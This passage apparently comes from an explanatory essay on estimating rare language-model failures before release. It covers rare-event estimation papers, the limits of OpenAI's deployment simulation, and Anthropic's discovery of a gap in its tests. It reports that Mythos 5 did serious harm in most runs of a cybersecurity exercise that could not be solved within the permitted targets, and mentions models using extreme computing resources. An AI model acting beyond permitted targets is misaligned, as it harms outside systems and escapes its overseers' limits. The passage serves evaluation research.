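Researchers are now trying to estimate smaller probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where ordinary sampling requires too many samples to be practical, and proposes a better way to score such estimates. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models, two of them frontier models, would use extreme amounts of computing resources in response to a prompt.

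OpenAI's simulation of deployment is realistic but cannot measure such low probabilities. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, but says the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would occur five million times in a trillion messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, and OpenAI still uses deliberately difficult tests to look for failures that rare.

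All these methods require someone to have already identified the failure and to have requests that might cause it. Before release, Anthropic had never given its models a cybersecurity exercise that showed mixed signs of being real and couldn't be solved within the permitted targets. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 did serious harm in about four out of five runs, so a few runs would have been enough to find the problem. The company has added the exercise to its standard tests and says that other gaps probably remain.
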